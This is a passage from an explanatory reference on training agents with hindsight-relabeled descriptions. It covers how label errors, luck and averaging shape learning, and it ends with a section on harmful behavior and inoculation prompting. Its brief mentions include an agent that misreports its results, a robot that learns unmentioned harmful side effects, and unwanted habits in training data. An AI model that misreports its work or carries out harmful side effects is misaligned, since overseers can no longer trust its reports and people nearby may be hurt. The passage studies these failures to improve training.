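No published study appears to have measured the time and accuracy of the same people demonstrating, describing and judging the same behavior. Ku and colleagues provide the closest comparison of time. Their annotators both described routes and followed other people's descriptions, which is similar to demonstrating a route on request. Describing a route took 458 seconds on average, and following a description took 132 seconds.

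Most of the extra time went into typing up the descriptions, because the annotators spoke them and then transcribed their own recordings. The recordings averaged only 60 seconds, so describing might have been faster than following if software had done the transcription. The comparison also favors demonstration because annotators could move through the building by clicking on the next location, which takes less skill than operating a robot arm. The study can't show which task people did more accurately, because a follower's success also depends on the description.

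The number of responses matters too. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the agent needed five to nine times as many descriptions as demonstrations to reach the same level. If it needed nine times as many, each description would have to take less than 15 seconds to compete with a 132-second demonstration. This comparison is rough, because the routes in those experiments were shorter, so both tasks would probably have taken less time.

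Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no form of feedback is best by every measure and that the choice depends on what users prefer. They don't rank the forms by how much effort they require, because that depends on the teacher. A computer science student might easily demonstrate an edit by writing a regular expression, while someone who doesn't program could only describe the result. A person with a motor impairment may be unable to steer a robot but able to describe its path, and the reverse may hold for someone with a disorder that affects speech.

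When a model writes the descriptions, effort matters much less. *AgentHER* processed 3,000 failed attempts in about 26 minutes for $2.98, or roughly a seventh of a cent per accepted example. At that price, a developer can afford to have several models check each description and to discard the doubtful ones.

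## What happens to the agent when a description is wrong?

The effect depends on the kind of error. Suppose a robot carries a mug to the kitchen counter and knocks over a glass on the way:

| Error | What the describer writes | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| False description | "Put the mug in the fridge" | To leave mugs on the counter when someone asks for them in the fridge |
| Vague description | "Move the mug" | To do any of the things it has done with mugs when someone asks it to move one |
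| Omission | "Put the mug on the counter" | To put mugs on the counter, and perhaps to knock over glasses on the way |

A check for accuracy would catch only the false description, since the other two are true.

A vague description pairs one instruction with several behaviors. Suppose the robot left nine mugs on the counter and dropped one in the sink, and the describer wrote "move the mug" each time. An agent that imitates these attempts will drop the mug in the sink about one time in ten when asked to move it. This has little effect on how the agent follows other instructions, but it wastes the attempts, because the agent learns nothing from them about the words "counter" and "sink".

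When a description leaves out something the agent did, the agent still learns to do it as part of following that instruction. If the robot knocked over a glass in one attempt out of 20, a robot trained to imitate those attempts will knock one over at about the same rate. Li and colleagues' masking, which excludes irrelevant actions from training, helps only if the describer notices the action and marks it.

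A false description teaches the agent the wrong behavior for an instruction that someone may later give. The damage from these errors depends on how often the agent does what is described.

### Why rare behaviors get the worst labels

The figures in the mug examples below are this reference's own calculations, not published results. Suppose that a robot puts the mug in the fridge in 2 percent of its attempts and leaves it on the counter in the rest. The describer chooses between two descriptions and is right 90 percent of the time. For 1,000 attempts, this gives:

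| What the robot did | Attempts | Labeled "in the fridge" | Labeled "on the counter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the mug in the fridge | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Left the mug on the counter | 980 | 98 | 882 |

Of the 116 examples labeled "in the fridge", 98 (84 percent) are false. Of the 884 labeled "on the counter", only two are false. So the describer's labels are almost always right about what the robot already does, but mostly false about what the owner wants.

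This example assumes that every mistake about a counter attempt produces the words "in the fridge". If the mistakes were spread evenly over ten different descriptions, only about ten counter attempts would get that label, and 35 percent of the "in the fridge" examples would be false. That share is much lower, but still far above the describer's overall error rate of 10 percent.

### What happens over repeated rounds

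A policy that matches the 116 examples will put the mug in the fridge 16 percent of the time when told to. That is poor, but it is eight times the original rate. If the robot makes new attempts with this policy, the describer will have more real successes to label.

To see where this leads, assume that there is one instruction and two possible behaviors, that the robot makes fresh attempts at the instruction in every round, and that the policy exactly matches the proportions in the examples with that label. The odds of right to wrong behavior then change as follows:

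new odds = old odds × P(description | right behavior) / P(description | wrong behavior)

Here the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1, so the odds grow ninefold each round. The share of right behavior goes from 2 percent to 16, then 62, then 94. If the describer is right only 60 percent of the time, the ratio is 1.5, and the right behavior needs ten rounds to pass 50 percent. Random errors therefore slow learning but don't change the agent's final behavior. The robot still has to succeed occasionally at the start, because odds of zero stay at zero.

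Errors that favor one wrong behavior are more dangerous. Suppose the robot puts half of the mugs in the fridge and half in the freezer. The describer calls the freezer "the fridge" 95 percent of the time. When the mug really goes in the fridge, the door sometimes blocks the view, so the describer writes "put the mug in the fridge" only 90 percent of the time. The ratio is now 0.9 / 0.95, slightly below 1:

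| Round | Mugs that go in the fridge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 6% |

Training favors the behavior that the describer most consistently describes as the task. The hidden reward in Misra and colleagues' work measures this same consistency. Even if the describer labels most successes correctly, the agent can still learn a different behavior if that behavior gets the same description more consistently.

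Vague descriptions and omissions often have a ratio of exactly 1. If the describer writes "put the mug in the fridge" equally often whether or not the robot breaks a glass, the odds of a breakage stay the same however many rounds of training follow. When the number of attempts is small, though, chance may make breakages more or less common.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar conclusion about language models that learn from a checker's noisy pass or fail marks. In their model, the outcome depends on how often the checker passes right answers minus how often it passes wrong ones. If the difference is positive, right answers take over, and errors affect only how long this takes. If it is negative, wrong answers take over. In the mug examples, the difference is 0.8 for the random errors and −0.05 for the freezer. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by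 adding errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python programs. Its accuracy on new problems rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative. They trained with GRPO instead of imitation, so the speed of change differs from the mug examples, but the direction depends on the same comparison.

Two papers on generative models that train on their own outputs also support this picture. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that if someone selects the preferred outputs before each round of training, the model converges on whatever the selection favors most, and its outputs become less varied. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers selections that contain mistakes or sabotage. The model can still converge on what users want, but it may not if the faulty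 selections run against users' preferences.

### Why a fixed dataset doesn't correct itself

Many systems relabel old trajectories once and train on the result. Training for longer on the 116 examples only brings the policy closer to their proportions, so it stays at about 16 percent. The improvement in later rounds comes from new attempts, in which the right behavior has become more common. A describer who relabels the old attempts sees the same 20 successes and 980 failures.

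A fixed dataset also prevents the gradual drift toward the freezer. The share of mugs in the fridge would fall from 50 to 49 percent after one round of training and stay there. Fresh attempts therefore help when the errors are random but do harm when the errors consistently favor the wrong behavior.

The developer can counteract the drift by including some correct demonstrations in every round. In the freezer example, if demonstrations make up 2 percent of the examples with the label, the right behavior settles at 38 percent instead of disappearing. If they make up more than about 5 percent, the right behavior completely replaces the wrong one. These small shares are enough because the describer favors the freezer only slightly. If the describer called every freezer "the fridge" but recognized a mug in the real fridge only half the time, more than half the examples would have to be demonstrations.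 Li and colleagues' mixture of relabeled attempts and demonstrations may protect against drift in this way, though they introduced it to keep training stable and didn't test it against consistent errors.

### Wrong labels and irrelevant ones

The base-rate calculation suggests that developers should look at the examples under each instruction, not at overall accuracy. Sumers, Marino and colleagues found evidence for this in a describer's real mistakes (*Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, 2023).

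In one experiment, an agent in a simulated house could lift objects but didn't know the names of the ten objects in the test. It made about 10,000 attempts to "lift an object". The vision-language model Flamingo then named the object in the last image of each attempt, and the agent trained by imitation on the attempts, with these names as labels. Before training, the agent lifted the requested object 7.1 percent of the time, close to chance. After training with perfect labels, it succeeded 97.9 percent of the time.

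Sumers and colleagues compared two ways of prompting Flamingo. In one, they simply asked it what the object was. In the other, they first showed it 32 labeled examples of the ten objects:

| Prompt | Labels with the correct name | Agent's success | Success after dropping the least confident half of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 54.7% | 64.4% | 66.1% |
| Question with examples | 77.2% | 52.9% | 78.6% |

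Flamingo's labels were more accurate when it was given examples, but they produced a worse agent. Without examples, its incorrect labels usually contained none of the ten names used in the test. It might call a racket "a ping pong paddle", which did little harm because nobody asked the agent for a ping pong paddle in the test. With examples, Flamingo tended to guess one of the ten names when it was uncertain, and it often named an object in the background. The agent learned from these incorrect labels to lift the wrong object when given one of those names.

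The important quantity is *precision*, which for a label such as "lift a car" is the share of attempts with that label in which the agent did lift a car. In a statistical comparison of 40 combinations of objects and label sets, Sumers and colleagues found that precision had about nine times as large an effect on success as the share of all attempts labeled correctly.

The examples did make Flamingo's confidence a better guide to whether it was right. The agent did best of all when the researchers dropped the half of the labels with the lowest confidence and trained it on the rest, which were fewer but more accurate.

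Another of their experiments shows what can happen when a describer consistently interprets words differently from the person giving instructions. The agent had to learn which objects were "food" and which were "toys". Flamingo recognized that the simulated fruit and vegetables looked like toy food, and often labeled them "toys" or "both", which was reasonable but not what the researchers meant. The resulting agent succeeded 60.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random choice. After Flamingo saw labeled images of two kinds of food and two kinds of toy, success rose to 82.8 percent. The describer had to learn how the person giving instructions used the words, which more accurate vision would not have taught it.

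### How much error an agent tolerates

The most direct way to measure how well an agent tolerates wrong descriptions is to add errors to them at set rates. Few studies have done this. Cideron and colleagues tested an agent that coped well with wrong attributes, but the errors were random and many descriptions were still partly right.

*PAVE* (2026) reports a similar test with success labels for a robot. The robot learned from demonstrations, corrections and its own attempts, and a separate model labeled the attempts. Randomly flipping some of these labels had the following effect on two sets of simulated tasks:

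| Labels flipped | Success, first set | Success, second set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| 10% | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| 20% | 82.7% | 41.1% |

The losses were moderate, partly because the demonstrations and corrections stayed accurate. *PAVE* also warns that random flips do not represent systematic errors in rare situations, such as when the robot has to recover from a mistake.

Descriptions that models write for real recordings can also be useful when many of them contain errors. Glossop and colleagues trained a navigation robot that improved despite many faulty descriptions. About 70 percent of the alternative movements they added were accurate. Some of the others would probably have ended in a collision, but the trained robot still avoided obstacles well.

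When Xu and colleagues shuffled the descriptions in the microwave task, success fell to zero. Most of the shuffled descriptions would have been false or irrelevant to the attempts they accompanied, so this extreme test doesn't show how many errors the method can tolerate.

They also removed individual safeguards, and each removal made the robot learn less from the same number of attempts:

- Without the option to answer "Nothing", the model wrote instructions for attempts in which the robot was idle or never touched an object. These attempts became false examples of success.
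- Without the option to answer "unsure", the model had to score unclear attempts as successes or failures, and some of these scores were probably wrong.
- Without the list of objects in the scene, its descriptions were less consistent and matched the scene less well.

The scoring step also protects against false descriptions. Suppose the model writes "put the tape in the bowl" but the agent didn't do this in any of the group's eight attempts. If the model then scores all eight correctly, instead of repeating its mistake, they all get 0 and the false description has no effect on training.

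### Label quality in AgentHER

The most detailed figures for language-model agents come from a later version of *AgentHER*. It keeps 200 WebArena tasks for testing and uses only the others to collect failures, so it avoids the overlap that weakened the earlier results. Human raters judged a sample of the new requests, and Qwen2.5-7B trained on the data from each version of the system:

| Version | False requests | Success on new tasks |
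|---|---|---|
| Two different models must approve | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| The same model must approve twice | 4.4% | 26.0% |
| One model must approve | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| No minimum confidence | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| Random requests | Not measured | 20.4% |
| Successful attempts only | None relabeled | 17.8% |

Adding a second, different model halved the share of false requests but raised success by only 0.8 points. Dropping the confidence requirement lowered success by 4.2 points, but the agent still did better than one trained only on successful attempts.

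The differences among the first three rows are uncertain. The raters found about ten false requests among the 169 that one model had approved, and about four among the 137 that two different models had approved. These numbers are too small to measure the benefit precisely. False requests also weren't the only influence on success, because a correct request can be paired with a poor example of how to fulfill it. When the system stopped discarding and down-weighting attempts with serious mistakes, 4.3 percent of the requests were false, fewer than with a single model as the judge, but success was lower, at 25.0 percent.

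Random requests did far less harm here than shuffled descriptions did in the microwave experiment. One likely reason is that the web agent also trained on 500 successful attempts with their original requests, and could learn the format of web commands from any attempt. The robot started with a success rate of zero and relied on relabeling to make progress.

*AgentHER* gives a rough bound for when imperfect descriptions are worth using. If a fraction p of the descriptions are correct, the harm from a false one must be less than p/(1 − p) times the benefit from a correct one. At p = 0.9, for example, the harm must be less than nine times the benefit.

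The bound can be misleading when p is an average over many instructions. In the first mug example, the describer is right 90 percent of the time overall, but only 16 percent of the "in the fridge" examples are correct. For training on that instruction to help overall, the harm from a false example must be less than a fifth of the benefit from a correct one.

### Declining to describe

The simplest remedy is to leave out doubtful descriptions, as Sumers and colleagues did when they dropped half of the labels. The system must then treat the attempts without descriptions as missing data. In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, a 2021 robotics paper, human annotators often wrote "do nothing" when they couldn't tell what a robot was doing. If these attempts had stayed in the data, the robot would have learned from many false examples of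 doing nothing, which could have crowded out rarer instructions. Removing them was important for performance on a physical robot.

Declining also discards good examples. In the human check of *AgentHER*, 12 of the 31 requests the system had rejected were valid. The loss could be greatest for unusual behavior, which a describer may find hardest to recognize. A developer who filters heavily may therefore have little data on the instructions that need it most.

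### Checking with another model

A second checker can help with confident mistakes, which a describer would not withhold. Suppose a checker reviews the 116 "in the fridge" examples, approving correct ones 90 percent of the time and false ones 10 percent of the time:

| Checker | Examples approved | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | 16% |
| Makes mistakes independently of the describer | 26 | 62% |
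| Makes the same mistake on half of the false examples | 70 | 23% |

An independent check improves the data as much as another round of attempts. But most of the benefit disappears if the same camera angle misleads both the checker and the describer in half of the false examples.

Language models do tend to share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models that choose the better of two responses. Their main group had ten judges, made from five models with two prompts each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean identical errors. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

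n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

By this measure, the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

Using a model from a different company did not reliably solve the problem. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as strongly correlated between companies as within one. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight model was only 0.07, but the smaller models were much less accurate. A majority vote that included them was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for three leading models alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language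 Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more errors, but unlike Hossain and colleagues, it found more overlap between models from the same developer.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), by contrast, found that models often made different mistakes when judging whether an agent's work met specific requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 was too strict on the coding tasks, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. A second model could therefore catch many of the first one's mistakes, but a low overlap doesn't show that errors are independent. If two models each made errors on 10 percent of the items independently, both would be wrong on only about 5 percent of the items that either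 got wrong. None of these studies tested descriptions for hindsight relabeling.

In an example from *AgentHER*, two different models approved a doubtful description of what an agent had done. A user had asked for a software project's open issues that nobody had updated in the last 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered them for recent updates and got eight. It then answered that there were eight open issues, all recent, apparently overlooking the other three. The new description treated the attempt as a response to a request to list all the open issues with their labels and dates. The agent had found this information, but the answer printed in the paper doesn't list it and gives the wrong total. An agent that imitates the whole attempt could learn to answer such requests with a faulty summary.

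### Rerunning the agent and asking people

Kirtania and colleagues rerun the agent on the rewritten task, so the description no longer has to be true of the original attempt. If the describer falsely claims that the robot put a mug in the fridge, the robot now has to try it, and a grader decides whether it succeeded. The false description is harmless if the new attempt does fulfill it, because the new trajectory replaces the old one. The quality of the data then depends on the grader's accuracy, and a grader who repeats the describer's mistake, such as calling the freezer "the fridge", would approve the wrong behavior.

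People can check a small sample to find consistent errors that models share. For *AgentHER*, three raters spent about three hours each on 200 requests per benchmark, or just under a minute per request. The sample included each type of failure in proportion, but such a check could still miss a consistent mistake about one rare request. In the mug example, a random sample of 200 attempts would contain only about 23 labeled "in the fridge". A developer who cares about that instruction would learn more by checking 200 attempts with that label instead.

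Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and the errors that judges share. A developer could use the same examples to choose which describer and checker to combine. But raters who are asked only whether a description is correct will approve descriptions that are vague or incomplete. To catch these problems, raters would also have to say what else the instruction could mean and what else the agent did.

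## Does learning from correct descriptions always improve the agent?

Learning from correct descriptions does not always improve the agent. If a description is true, the agent did reach the described outcome, but it may have done so inefficiently or be unable to do it again. If the agent made the attempts while following other instructions, imitating those attempts can even make a good agent worse. The agent also can't learn a behavior from descriptions if no attempt contains it.

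### Clumsy successes

An agent trained to imitate an attempt also learns its detours. If a robot carries a mug twice around the kitchen before putting it in the fridge, it will learn to make the two laps too if it is trained on that attempt.

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) studied a simple form of this training in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, using states instead of sentences as goals. In their method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, the agent attempts a goal, the system relabels the attempt, and the agent imitates all the relabeled attempts so far. The system treats each action as a correct way to reach every later state in the trajectory in the number of steps the agent took, so a 50-step trajectory yields 1,225 examples. Unlike hindsight experience replay (HER), the method uses no reward or value function.

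Ghosh and colleagues count an attempt as a success whenever the agent is at the goal when it ends, so by their definition the two laps aren't a mistake. They concede that an agent could therefore learn roundabout routes, but in their experiments it learned fairly direct ones. On five simulated tasks, such as pushing an object and landing a spacecraft, their method generally did as well as HER or better.

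One remedy is to tell the agent how many steps it has left, so it can learn to associate the laps with having many steps left. This sped up learning in the landing task but slowed it in the pushing task, where the agent explored less effectively. Q-learning can find shortcuts, but it requires a reward for every goal. Masking, which Li and colleagues used, requires a describer who can tell which actions mattered. Detours are a minor problem if the agent is already capable or the labeled segments last only a second or two.

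### Lucky successes

Now suppose the robot has two ways to get a mug into the fridge. Placing it on the shelf always works. Tossing it works half the time, and otherwise the mug lands on the floor. At first the robot tosses 80 mugs out of 100:

| Action | Attempts | In the fridge | On the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Place | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The description "put the mug in the fridge" is true of 60 attempts, 40 of them tosses. A robot that imitates these attempts will toss the mug two-thirds of the time and succeed 67 percent of the time. That is better than the original 60 percent, but the robot could succeed every time by always placing the mug. The 40 tosses that landed on the floor show the risk of tossing, but they have a different label. Recording more attempts of the same kind wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same.

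In *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022), Paster, McIlraith and Ba found this problem in agents instructed to reach a target score. In one example, a safe action always earned 1 point, while a gamble earned 1 point half the time but averaged −2.5 points overall. An agent told to earn 1 point gambled a third of the time, so its average score was −0.17. In a simplified version of the puzzle game *2048*, using 20 times as much training data did not improve this kind of agent.

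They also prove which labels are safe to train on. Each chance outcome must be as common among attempts with a given label as among all attempts with the same actions. "Put the mug in the fridge" fails this test because every toss with that label landed in the fridge. "Toss the mug at the fridge" would pass because it also covers the misses. But owners care where the mug ends up, so a describer can't simply stop mentioning outcomes.

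Paster and colleagues propose sorting the attempts into groups that don't depend on luck, then labeling each attempt with its group's average score. All the tosses would then get the same mediocre label, including the ones that landed in the fridge. This method raised the success rate in *2048* from 57 to 81 percent. However, the system has to learn to predict the environment, and the sorting is sensitive to training settings. The researchers tested the method only with scores as goals, not with sentences or images.

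Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that when an agent practices a single task, imitating its successes never lowers its success rate, even if outcomes are partly random. The proof assumes that the new policy exactly matches the proportions of actions in the successful attempts. But the improvement can be tiny. In one example, an agent chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time. One round of imitation raises its success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, which is 1 percent of the possible gain.

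This failure is at least easy to detect. Russo shows that the relative benefit of the new action choices in each situation equals a measure of how much the policy changed there. A developer can therefore check for the failure by comparing the old and new policies on the successful attempts, without running the agent again. If the two policies barely differ, the training achieved little.

Repeating the process can overcome luck. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that an agent that keeps making new attempts and imitating the successes approaches the best policy that uses only actions it already takes. In the fridge example, placing is twice as likely to succeed as tossing, so the odds of placing double each round, and its share rises from 20 percent to 33, 50, 67 and then 80 percent. Luck here, like a describer's random errors,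 slows the agent down without changing what it eventually learns. In Russo's example, though, the agent would need 148 rounds to choose the better action 95 percent of the time.

Keeping only exceptional results can make the agent worse, because those results may come from luck. Russo gives an example with 99 erratic options, which score 0.5 on average, and one reliable option, which averages 0.9. If the agent imitates only attempts that score above a moderately high cutoff, it favors the reliable option. With a very high cutoff, it imitates erratic options that occasionally score extremely well, and its average score falls.

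### Luck in hindsight experience replay

Andrychowicz and colleagues' method estimates the value of actions instead of imitating them, but luck affects it too. Suppose a shortcut stops a robot 75 percent of the time. The system chooses substitute goals from the places the robot reached, so it chooses a goal beyond the shortcut only when the robot got through. In the relabeled data for that goal, the shortcut always works.

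Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) call this survivorship bias in *USHER*. In one of their simulations, a car trained with HER learned to run red lights. Their correction compares the probability of reaching the substitute goal before and after each step. If getting through the shortcut raised this probability from 25 to 100 percent, the step counts for about a quarter as much in training. The system also draws some goals at random, so that attempts in which the robot got stuck also count.

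With the correction, a simulated robot that threw a ball in unpredictable wind hit its target 75 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for HER. The two methods did about equally well on robot-arm tasks without randomness. The correction requires about 2.5 times as many neural network evaluations per update. Schramm and colleagues found that it worked best when they kept its adjustments small, which leaves some of the bias but stops a few examples from dominating.

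*ARCHER*, an earlier method (Lanka and Wu, 2018), instead gives relabeled goals more weight than original ones in training. This is simpler, but it gives a lucky crossing the same extra weight as a safe one.

Luck matters little when an action nearly always has the same effect. According to Paster and colleagues, the problem is easy to miss because many standard tests work this way. Russo points out that text generation also avoids the problem, because each word the model chooses is simply added to the text. But when a language-model agent uses live websites or talks to customers, the same action can have different effects.

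### Attempts made under other instructions

The guarantees for a single task don't hold for an agent that learns to follow many instructions from a shared pool of attempts. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) shows this in an example with two actions and two goals.

In household terms, suppose an owner asks equally often for a mug on the left shelf and on the right shelf. The robot has one movement for each shelf, and each movement ends on its own shelf 60 percent of the time and on the other shelf 40 percent of the time. The robot already does the best it can, always using the left movement for the left shelf and the right movement for the right. After 100 attempts, a describer reports correctly where each mug ended up:

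| Movement | Attempts | Left shelf | Right shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Right | 50 | 20 | 30 |

Of the 50 attempts labeled "put the mug on the left shelf", 20 used the movement for the right shelf. The robot therefore learns to use the wrong movement 40 percent of the time, and its success rate falls from 60 to 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). It stays at 52 percent in further rounds.

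The damage comes entirely from the 20 attempts the robot made for the right shelf. If the system had used only attempts made for the left shelf, all 30 successes would have shown the left movement, and the robot would have lost nothing.

The loss shrinks quickly as the environment becomes more predictable. If each movement works 90 percent of the time, success falls from 90 to 82 percent. If each works 99 percent of the time, success falls from 99 to 98 percent, and if the movements always work, it doesn't fall at all.

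Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explain the general pattern. They show that relabeling and imitation together amount to two steps:

1. **Averaging.** The system mixes the agent's behavior under all its instructions into one policy.
2. **Improvement.** For each instruction, it multiplies the probability of each action in this mixture by the action's chance of leading to the requested outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

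In the shelf example, averaging erases the robot's knowledge of which movement belongs to which shelf, leaving each movement with a probability of 0.5. The improvement step recovers only part of that knowledge because the two movements have such similar chances of success.

The second step always helps, but the first can do more harm than the second repairs. In one example, a single round reduced the agent's reward by 13 percent. In another, with three tasks, repeated rounds left the agent worse at two of them than when it started. In a further test, an agent had to reach one location nine times as often as another. It learned a nearly optimal route to the common destination but not to the rare one, because the average behavior mostly led to the common one.

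Ghosh and colleagues proved that their method raises a lower limit on the agent's performance. This doesn't contradict the examples, because performance can fall while a lower limit on it rises. They also proved that in a deterministic environment, the policy that best fits the relabeled data is optimal if the data cover every possible action.

### Undoing the average

To remove the averaging step, Eysenbach and colleagues train a second policy that imitates all the attempts without seeing any instruction. They then combine three policies:

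new policy ∝ old policy × relabeled policy / average policy

The relabeled policy is the one that ordinary relabeling and imitation would produce. For the left shelf, it gives the left movement a probability of 0.6, while the average policy gives it 0.5, so the ratio is 1.2 for the left movement and 0.8 for the right. A robot that already always uses the left movement keeps doing so, because the right movement's old probability of zero stays at zero. A robot that starts out choosing at random uses the correct movement 60 percent of the time after one round, 69 percent after two, 77 percent after three, and eventually always.

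On the tasks that Ghosh and colleagues used, the correction improved the median result by only 3 percent. When the researchers made the data less balanced, the median improvement was 149 percent when most of the recorded actions were poor and 62 percent when the goals came from a narrow range. The correction therefore matters most when different instructions call for different actions in the same situation and some actions or instructions are much more common than others. Averaging has no effect if each instruction takes the agent to different places, and it can help if the instructions call for similar actions.

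The main drawback follows from the formula. If the robot never places mugs in the fridge when asked to, the old policy gives this action a probability of zero, and the correction keeps it there. Ordinary relabeling could have learned the action from an attempt the robot made under another instruction, because the averaging step lets an agent learn from its accidents.

The mathematical guarantee also requires the system to discard any attempt that would have been much more or less likely under the new instruction than under the original one. Eysenbach and colleagues left this rule out of their main experiments. In a side test, discarding such attempts didn't hurt performance.

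### Why exact weights break down

The exact correction from *Hindsight policy gradients* keeps such attempts but weights each by how likely its actions are under the new instruction compared with the original one. In the shelf example, the optimal robot would never use the right-shelf movement for the left shelf, so the 20 misleading attempts get a weight of 0 and the 30 good ones get a weight of 1.

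This works well for a single action, but over a longer attempt the ratios for the steps multiply. Suppose that at each step the robot chose equally often between two movements, but under the new instruction it would choose the first 75 percent of the time. Each first movement multiplies the weight by 1.5, and each second movement multiplies it by 0.5. The average weight over many attempts is exactly 1, whatever their length, so the correction is right on average. But a typical attempt contains equal numbers of both movements, and each pair multiplies its weight by 0.75:

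| Steps | Typical weight | Attempts worth as much as one made under the new instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.0008 | 70,000 |
| 100 | 0.0000006 | 4.9 billion |

The last column is the average squared weight, a common rule of thumb for how much data the weighting wastes. As attempts get longer, most get little weight and a few rare ones get enormous weight, so the result depends on whether the data happen to include those few.

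Xu and colleagues avoided this collapse by using only the ratio for the current step. Imitation uses no weights, so it avoids the instability but still has the averaging problem. The exact weights are practical when attempts last a few steps or when the two instructions call for nearly the same actions.

Exact weights, even when stable, remove some of the appeal of relabeling. If a robot almost never puts mugs in the fridge when asked, an attempt in which it did so by accident gets a very small weight. On average, the corrected update is the same as if the robot had practiced the fridge instruction directly, and a robot that almost always fails learns very little from that. Relabeled attempts can teach new behavior faster than direct practice only if the update keeps some bias.

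### Behavior that never occurs

None of these corrections can supply an action that the agent never takes. In Brun and Sun's analysis, each round multiplies an action's probability by a measure of how well it works, so a probability of zero stays at zero. This is why their proof guarantees only the best policy that uses actions the agent already takes.

Very rare actions cause nearly the same problem. Suppose the robot places a mug in the fridge once in 10,000 attempts, which always works, and otherwise uses a movement that works 10 percent of the time. With unlimited data, the odds of placing the mug grow tenfold each round, so placing becomes the usual choice within about four rounds. But a batch of 1,000 attempts has a 90 percent chance of containing no examples of placing, and imitating such a batch makes placing even less likely. Russo warns that progress could stall like this because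 nothing forces the agent to explore.

Relabeling across instructions makes it less likely that a behavior is missing from the data, since the robot might place a mug in the fridge when someone asks it to clear the table. It can't help if the agent never produces the behavior under any instruction, as with ADEL when it had no exploration policy. Li and colleagues' theoretical limit for language-model agents also guarantees nothing if the relabeled data never include a situation that an expert would encounter.

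Developers can add demonstrations, which requires someone who can perform the task, or make the agent's behavior more random. Xu and colleagues varied how random their robot's movements were and found that a moderate amount worked best. The robot explored too few behaviors when there was too little randomness, while too much made its attempts incoherent and gave the describer less to describe.

Relabeling may itself help keep behavior varied. After 40 rounds of training on the microwave task, the robot trained without relabeling kept approaching the same mug in much the same way. The robot trained with relabeling handled objects in more varied ways, possibly because it got credit for several behaviors instead of having them all marked as failures. Coverage is less of a problem for agents that are already capable, because their attempts are more likely to include the parts of a new task.

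## Can descriptions keep an agent from harmful or deceptive behavior?

Descriptions alone can't keep an agent from harmful behavior, because they contain no judgment of what the agent did. If a household robot throws a knife across the kitchen, "throw the knife across the kitchen" is a correct description, and training on it makes the robot better at throwing knives when told to. Chan and colleagues' agent learned to obey "Reach red lava" in the same way.

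An agent that learns only from descriptions never learns to refuse, because every training example pairs an instruction with behavior that carries it out. The developer therefore has to control who may give the agent which instructions, and separately judge which attempts to train on.

Discarding the knife attempt doesn't guarantee safety. Relabeling works because agents recombine what they have learned, so a robot that has learned "pick up the knife" and "throw the ball" may be able to throw a knife without having practiced it.

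### Side effects that nobody mentions

Suppose a robot puts a mug in the fridge 100 times and breaks a plate in 10 of those attempts. If every description mentions only the mug, a robot that imitates these attempts will also break a plate about one time in ten.

Now suppose the describer notices eight of the ten breakages and labels those attempts "put the mug in the fridge and break a plate." That leaves 92 examples with the plain instruction, two of which include a breakage, so the rate falls to about 2 percent. But the robot has also learned an instruction for breaking plates.

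The closest experimental evidence comes from language models that answer questions. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, trained models on answers that mostly combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as historical background with dangerous advice about extreme sports. They paired the mixed answers with a prompt that asked for the unwanted trait. A few clean answers, repeated until they filled a quarter of the training, had prompts that didn't ask for it. The researchers then introduced two kinds of mistakes:

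- They put mixed answers under the prompts meant for clean ones, which resembles overlooking a broken plate. The unwanted trait then appeared substantially more often when nobody asked for it.
- They put clean answers under the prompt meant for mixed ones, which resembles reporting a breakage that didn't happen. This made comparatively little difference.

These results suggest that a describer who isn't sure whether a plate broke should mention it. But if the describer reported a breakage every time, the robot would have no clean examples of the plain instruction. In the experiments, models retained less of the wanted trait when every example, clean or not, was paired with the prompt asking for the unwanted trait.

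### Asking for bad behavior during training

Dymkiewicz and colleagues built on *inoculation prompting*, which two groups introduced in October 2025. Developers normally remove or correct bad behavior they find in training data. With inoculation prompting, they keep the behavior and change the prompt to ask for it. After training, they remove the request and hope the behavior disappears with it.

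Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this in four settings:

| Training data | Unwanted habit | What the added prompt told the model |
|---|---|---|
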